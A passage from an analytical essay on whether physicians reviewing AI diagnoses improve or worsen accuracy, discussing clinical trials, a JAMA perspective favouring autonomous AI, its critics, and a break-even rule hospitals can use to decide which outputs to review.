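The clinical evidence looks similar but milder. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Liu and colleagues' review of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The newest meta-analyses, including Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, cover language models specifically, and they also report the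 average gain over clinicians alone. Hospitals need that comparison when deciding whether to buy a model, but it doesn't show whether clinicians improve on the model.

Results differ widely between individual studies. *RareLens* (2026) tested a system for rare diseases that had to get a case right from start to finish. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%. If all three faced comparable cases, the physicians using the system must have failed in at least 53% of the cases it got right alone, and in more if they succeeded in any that it got wrong. By contrast, *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* compared radiologists with two models on 127 brain tumours. The radiologists' first diagnosis was right in 69.3% of cases, against 50.4% and 44.9% for the models, even though only the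 models had written reports. Trainees scored 48.0%, about the same as the models. Both models are old, but the same product could clearly be worse than one member of a department and as good as another.

### Doctors, doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

In the most cited trial in this dispute, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. A random half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

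The doctors had access to GPT-4 but were not shown the finished answers that scored 92%. Some of the 16-point gap may come from questions they never asked or asked badly, so these figures don't prove that doctors ruin good advice, though people often read them that way. A trial in which every doctor read GPT-4's full answer before deciding would be a better test of review.

Goh's team then ran a trial on management, meaning what to do for a patient once the likely diagnosis is known. *AI Consilium* reports that this time physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, though they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett's trial, which set up the model to work with doctors, also did not show that doctors improved on the model alone.

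In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the triage nurse's notes for 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model reached the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, while two attending doctors did so in 55% and 50%. Doctors who later saw the lists of diagnoses could rarely tell which ones the AI had written, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result.

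That is about 51 patients against 42 and 38. The gap is suggestive, but it rests on two doctors and one hospital, and the doctors worked from text without seeing the patients. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, also points out that urgent decisions in emergency care tend to be about who needs care first, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, rather than the diagnosis. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, told JMIR that the results validate the model's diagnostic performance on real clinical data but don't mean that deploying it would change patient care.

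Brodeur's emergency study compared doctors with the model, so it is evidence about e and p, the error rates of the expert alone and the AI alone. It can't show a buyer what would have happened if the doctors had reviewed the model's answers.

### The argument that review makes care worse

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. Some news reports called it a study. It is a perspective essay with no new trial in it, and the argument runs roughly like this:

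1. Language models already match or beat doctors at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The models' lead will grow, because they are improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. Once an AI is consistently better than people at a task, it is also better than people working with it.
4. Doctors who review such an AI will therefore make care worse, and AI alone will probably be ready for some medical workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

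Much evidence supports the claim about present ability, though most of it comes from cases on paper. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of them. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet. In one trial with patients, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care. That result is impressive, but adjusting insulin is a very narrow medical task.

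The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). epocrates also notes that Emanuel and his co-authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their main evidence that pairs do worse than AI alone is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, whose experiments all predate July 2023. (They could fairly reply that people's response to advice changes more slowly than the models do.)

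I think the prediction of a growing lead is half right. Models have kept improving, but the evidence that doctors lose skill is mixed, since the drop in Poland did not recur in Norway. Emanuel also told Southwick (2026), in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power cut takes the computers down. Those doctors would have to keep practising, which would be difficult in a hospital that hands the whole task to AI.

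The argument depends mostly on the step from "AI is better than people" to "AI is better than people working with it". This doesn't follow from the error rates alone. Suppose that an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor alone in 20%. If she corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers, the final error rate is 7.8%, so she improves on the AI despite being less accurate alone. If she wrongly changes 6% instead, the rate rises to 11.4%. Vaccaro's results show that people have more often resembled the second doctor, though only the arrangements that researchers chose to test are covered. The 52 clinical studies support the step even less. As Medical Economics quotes them, physician-AI teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better partner, which doesn't show that the teams did worse than the AI.

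Emanuel's illustration is an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and he is surely correct about that case. Such an AI would make one error in 1,000 answers, and a doctor who caught 60% of errors would do net harm if she also changed more than about one in 1,700 right answers to wrong ones. But o3 was wrong in 40% of its cases, which were very hard. At that error rate, a doctor who catches only 30% of the errors does net harm only if she spoils more than 20% of the right answers. The illustration shows what happens if AI becomes nearly perfect, but a buyer has to decide about the product on sale now.

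Critics have also attacked the financial interests behind the essay. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, which is a complaint about JAMA rather than a defence of the essay. The interests are a reason to look carefully at which studies the essay left out, but they don't make its arithmetic wrong.

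### The replies

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test is the same as practising medicine. The man with the torn aorta might well want a doctor, but he would mostly want whoever is less likely to give him a blood thinner. Whyte's question doesn't establish whether that is the doctor or the model.

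Whyte's objections to the evidence are better. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his complaint that several of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that not all of them support the thesis. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a forecast for the next four. This is a reasonable reply, but a forecast doesn't justify removing reviewers today.

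Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, concedes that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he questioned whether AI could get those facts from patients, and pointed to the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, in which lay users got much less out of the models than the researchers did. Wachter published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They argue that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's case, and that a person who really had the worst headache of her life would say so. This is a fair criticism of the trial. But patients also leave things out when they describe their own symptoms, so it is too strong to say that such omissions "wouldn't happen" with real patients.

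Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and reviewers rated its recommendations above those of the physicians. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so the study may not test review at all. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discussing what appears to be the same study, adds that it covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, that the reviewers were not blinded, and that the AI declined to give a recommendation in 21% of cases. If an AI answers when it is confident and leaves the rest to a doctor, that is a good reason to review only selected cases, but not to remove the doctor.

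Emanuel and Baker-Butler also compare expert-reviewed AI to human drivers with automatic safety features, who they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Waymo's record comes from real roads, but Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the studies behind the essay weren't based on real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven".

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps of care and have often found that patients were no better off. This difficulty applies to both camps. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the checker improved the records without a demonstrable effect on treatment failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. So nobody has shown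 whether patients in general practice do better with AI alone or with reviewed AI.

### What review does besides catching errors

A reader commenting on Prasad's post offered an explanation for the Goh result that I find quite persuasive. In a vignette the facts are complete and true, because an expert assembled them, so a doctor who reviews the AI's answer has nothing to add. In a clinic the record may be wrong, and the doctor may be the only one trying to find out whether it is. She can press on a patient's abdomen, compare the blood pressure in his two arms, or ask his wife when the pain began.

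This is a strong reason to keep a person with the patient, but that person doesn't need to have the last word on the diagnosis. The doctor could enter the difference in blood pressure into the chatbot and let it answer again. Gathering facts this way lowers the AI's error rate p. A hospital should therefore measure the gathering of facts separately from the final decision on the diagnosis.

Consent is different because the right answer depends partly on the patient's wishes. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery or radiation risks incontinence and sexual problems, and what each man should do depends on how he feels about those risks. Catch rates don't measure whether a decision reflects those feelings. Someone has to explain the options and listen. A chatbot could do much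 of the explaining, but a patient may reasonably want a person to do it.

Hospitals easily confuse two purposes of expert review, accountability and accuracy. In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians surveyed said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The law mostly assumes that they do. But in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asks whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible when an AI that was right the last 20 times goes wrong. If a doctor signs outputs faster than she can check them, the patient has someone to sue but very little protection from errors. A hospital could itself take responsibility for the product and name a person accountable for its measured error rate.

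Review may also be worth having if it prevents a few terrible errors, even if it adds many small ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 would kill the patient, and a reviewer catches half of these but orders ten needless scans per 1,000 patients. Her review prevents one death for every 20 needless scans, which most people would think worthwhile. This calculation no longer holds if she also replaces good treatments with bad ones. To catch terrible errors, a hospital might therefore let the reviewer stop dangerous treatments and order tests, but not change the diagnosis on her own.

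Some products build in human control without requiring a person to review each output. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the software can withhold advice or send the patient to get help. This lets the clinician make decisions carefully and without hurry, but it suits tasks with a numerical target better than tasks like assessing chest pain.

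### A decision rule for a buyer

A buyer can apply the break-even point from the formula for final error to each group of outputs separately. The groups might be those that a checker flags and those it doesn't, or chest pain and everything else. With the group's own error rate p, catch rate c and spoil rate w, review lowers the number of errors in the group only if

**p > w ÷ (w + c)**

The steps are then:

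1. Measure the experts' error rate without the AI, using their normal resources, and the AI's error rate on the same cases.
2. Measure p, c and w for each group.
3. If every group passes the test, review every output. If only some pass, review those.
4. Add up the errors under the best of these arrangements. If the experts make fewer errors without the AI, don't use it.

Take the checker that flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors in flagged outputs and spoil 10% of the right answers there. In unflagged outputs they catch 40% and spoil 2%. (These rates are invented.) The break-even points are about 14% for flagged outputs and 4.8% for the rest. For two products with different error rates, the results are:

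| Errors in 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no review | 50 | 200 |
| Review of every output | 49 | 110 |
| Review of flagged outputs only | 36 | 112 |

With the better product, only 1.2% of unflagged outputs are wrong, so reviewing them removes 4 errors and adds 17. The hospital should therefore review only the flagged outputs. With the worse product, 5.3% of unflagged outputs are wrong, and reviewing everything is barely better than reviewing only the flagged ones. If the hospital's experts make 80 errors in 1,000 cases when working alone, the hospital should use the better product with selective review and not use the worse one. If they make 150, even the worse product helps.

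Sometimes no group passes, and the AI alone has the lowest error rate. The hospital then has to ask whether a different arrangement would raise c or lower w, or whether it wants the review for another purpose, such as consent. The law may also require a person to oversee the product.

Experts should probably review chest pain cases whatever the checker's result, since even a few errors there may be deadly. Where the measurements are too rough to tell which side of the break-even point a group is on, the hospital should keep reviewing that group and collect more cases. The records from an unnecessary review will show that it was unnecessary, but errors in unread outputs can go unnoticed unless someone regularly checks a random sample.
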